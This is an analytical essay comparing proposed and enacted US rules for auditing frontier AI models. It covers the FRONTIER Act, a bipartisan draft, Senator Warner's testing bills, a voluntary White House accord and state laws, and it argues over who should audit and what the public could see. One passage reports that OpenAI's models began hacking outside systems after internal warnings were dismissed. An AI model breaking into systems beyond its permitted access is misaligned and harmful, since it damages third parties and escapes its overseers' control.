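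The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced. If Congress doesn't pass it by January 3, 2027, when the current term ends, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. If the next Congress passed the same text in July 2027, the rules for verifiers would be due by the end of that year. Developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier, so the first report might not arrive until the middle of 2029. If the department never licensed anyone, the duty to hire a verifier would never begin.

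### The earlier draft and its rivals

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. Under the draft, one licensed verifier would have done both jobs for every developer with annual revenue above $500 million. Its reports would have gone to CAISI and to state attorneys general who asked for them, and would have been exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. The public would have received only periodic summaries of findings across companies. The FRONTIER Act would instead make developers publish a summary and a redacted copy of every audit report, a large improvement for anyone outside government.

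The draft's audit rules would also have expired after three years. With the first audit due after one year and others every six months, there would have been about four rounds. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Some in industry objected to its "aggressive auditing regime", a phrase quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

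Senator Mark Warner prefers government testers. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) describes his Secure AI Development Act, which would require testing of the most advanced models before release. The bill defines frontier models by their capabilities rather than by the computing power used to train them. King & Spalding notes that companies would have to provide access but would not need approval to release a model or have to fix what the testers found. The director of the National Security Agency would send the companies nonbinding guidance.

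On September 29, the day of the accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass another mandatory-review bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, by unanimous consent. A single objection blocks a bill under this procedure, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate never voted, so the episode doesn't show how much support the bill had. The bill was one of two AI safety bills that Republican senators stopped that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

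Senators from both parties had been negotiating a bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By late September, the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

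Anthropic circulated its own bill, which became public in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could order a model blocked without going to court first.

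| Federal instrument | What the auditor checks | Who audits | Access | Who sees the findings | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of June 2 (voluntary) | Cybersecurity of certain frontier models | Government | The model, up to 30 days before release | Officials and the developer | No penalty in the order |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Whether a company's own controls work | Any independent auditor or evaluator | No stated terms | A committee of the company's board | The board should see to repairs |
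| Great American AI Act (draft) | Compliance with the act, and adequacy of risk controls | Licensed verifier | Whatever is reasonably necessary | Officials; the public gets combined summaries | Fines for breaking the act |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit (bill) | Whether a developer followed its own framework | Competent outsider with no financial tie | Whatever is reasonably necessary | The public, with redactions | Fines of up to $1 million a day |
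| FRONTIER Act, verification (bill) | Whether risk controls are adequate | Licensed verifier | The same, with limits disclosed | The public, with redactions | A plan for corrections, or suspension if the risk is imminent |
| Secure AI Development Act (bill) | Security threats from frontier models | Government | The model, before release | Officials, who send the developer guidance | No duty to make repairs |

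### What three states have enacted

States have gone further than Congress. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes new laws in Illinois, California and Virginia. The coalition is an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on some of these measures, so it isn't a neutral judge of their merits.

Of these laws, only Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker has signed, requires an audit. Frontier developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risk, update it every year and undergo an annual independent audit. The law also sets rules for the auditor's access, how long records are kept and how results are published. Like the annual audit proposed in the FRONTIER Act, this audit checks developers partly against commitments they wrote themselves.

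California has focused first on auditors. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups that will develop standards and procedures for verification organizations. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. The bills address PwC's complaint that the word "audit" means little without accepted standards, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor. The register could also shut out researchers like those behind Gender Shades unless the state defined "audit" narrowly, to cover only paid assurance work.

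Virginia's HB 797 only requires the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study licensing for independent AI auditors and recommend legislation, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

### State laws that Congress might override

Most of the detailed federal proposals would override some state laws. The Great American AI Act draft would stop states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still regulate how people use AI after its release, so New York City's hiring law would remain in force. Illinois's audits would be harder to classify because a framework for catastrophic risk covers both development and release, so the courts would probably have to decide. The override would begin as soon as the draft became law, but the first federal audits could come a year later, which might leave a period with no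 compulsory audits.

The FRONTIER Act's override is narrower but would affect Illinois more directly. According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, it covers three functions instead of all of model development. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists these as new obligations on developers for risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and adds that states would keep their authority over consumer protection and the protection of minors. Illinois's audit requirement appears to be the kind of law the Act would displace. It is less clear whether the Act would displace California's register, because the register regulates auditors instead of developers.

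The Senate negotiators' draft and Anthropic's bill would also override state AI laws. Anthropic has said the wording in its bill that would do this was "not precise enough" and has promised to rewrite it. The accord and the June order don't change state law.

There is a reasonable case for a single national standard, since a frontier developer sells the same model in every state and passing several slightly different audits adds little safety. But the federal audit would have to be at least as strict as the state audit it replaced and start before the state one stopped.

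### Who should do the checking

Supporters of self-policing can argue that it is faster, since six competing or closely linked companies accepted the accord in a day, while the FRONTIER Act's verifiers might not report for years. Companies can also revise a voluntary standard as models change. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who signed the accord, called it only "a start".

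The counterargument is that a promise is least effective when a company most wants to break it. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team and a board committee might have taken those warnings more seriously, but under the accord nobody outside the company would know if they hadn't. The accord also doesn't apply to developers that didn't sign it.

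Supporters of mandatory private audits argue that private verifiers can keep up with the technology better than a statute can. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the FRONTIER Act the most promising proposal so far because it licenses verifiers "instead of baking detailed technical standards into law". Fathom, which advocates this approach, adds that verifiers would compete to improve their methods and that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved inadequate in practice.

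Competition improves audits only if customers want strict ones, and here the customers are the developers. Revoking licences is also a weak remedy for rare disasters, because a lenient verifier could approve dangerous models for years before a catastrophe exposed it, and revocation would then come too late to prevent the harm. The system therefore depends on officials using their power to order repeat assessments before anything goes wrong. Having the department assign the verifiers, as Gujarat does, would also help.

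Government testers don't depend on developers for business. They may also know classified details about weapons and cyberattacks that no private auditor could safely hold, so they are the natural choice to test for some of the most dangerous abilities. However, the public may learn little from their work, as the secret framework shows. The government also wants American AI companies to succeed and buys their products, so it isn't a disinterested examiner, and an administration could be harsher on companies it dislikes. Under Warner's Secure AI Development Act, the testers couldn't make a developer fix anything, although a law could give them that power.

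Having a government laboratory run the audit instead of a private firm doesn't make the measurement problem any easier either. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors intend.

A fourth group would put liability or substantive rules ahead of audits. The Senate negotiators' duty of care is the closest example. If a developer had to pay for harm that reasonable care would have prevented, it would have a reason to look for dangers no auditor had thought of, and it couldn't defend itself with a certificate alone. Rules against specific conduct would also give auditors something definite to check. Some governments are already turning to the courts. Lau and colleagues report that Florida has sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent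 safety guardrails.

Liability works less well for the largest harms. If a company worth $100 billion caused $1 trillion in damage, it could pay for at most a tenth of the damage, so it would have too little reason to prevent it. Victims would also need evidence of what the company knew, and audit reports are one place to find it. A published audit that criticised a developer would help people sue it, so developers would have the same motive as New York's employers to avoid unfavourable findings. Making audits compulsory partly removes their ability to do so. Liability and audits therefore work better together, and the disagreement is about which to enact first. Enacting rules first makes sense for conduct that people can already define, such as breaking into other companies' computers. For dangers that nobody can yet measure well, inspection would at least help lawmakers write better rules.

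### What the public could check

Under the June order and Warner's testing bill, the evidence would go mainly to officials and the developer. Under the accord, it stays inside the company. California's public register will list auditors but not their audits. Of the enacted laws, only Illinois's requires developers to publish results from audits of frontier models.

The FRONTIER Act would give the public the most detail. The annual audit would disclose which methods the auditor used, who did the work and what conflicts of interest they had. Verifiers would also state in their reports what they couldn't see. A journalist could use this information to compare two developers' audits, or to ask why one developer had refused a request for data.

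Developers could redact trade secrets, security details and their "risk-prevention mechanisms", which are among the main things an auditor examines. They would have to describe and justify what they removed from the report. The Commerce Department could review a redaction to a verifier's report if federal officials or a participating state attorney general thought it removed too much, but journalists and academics would have no right to request a review. Letting them do so would take little extra effort, since the department would already have a review procedure.

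Even a full report wouldn't let readers repeat the tests, so they would have to trust the auditor's account of evidence they couldn't see. A redacted report can still be useful if the auditor says how the missing material affected its opinion, as METR did in its October review of Anthropic. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could remove such a statement from a verifier's report only on the listed grounds.
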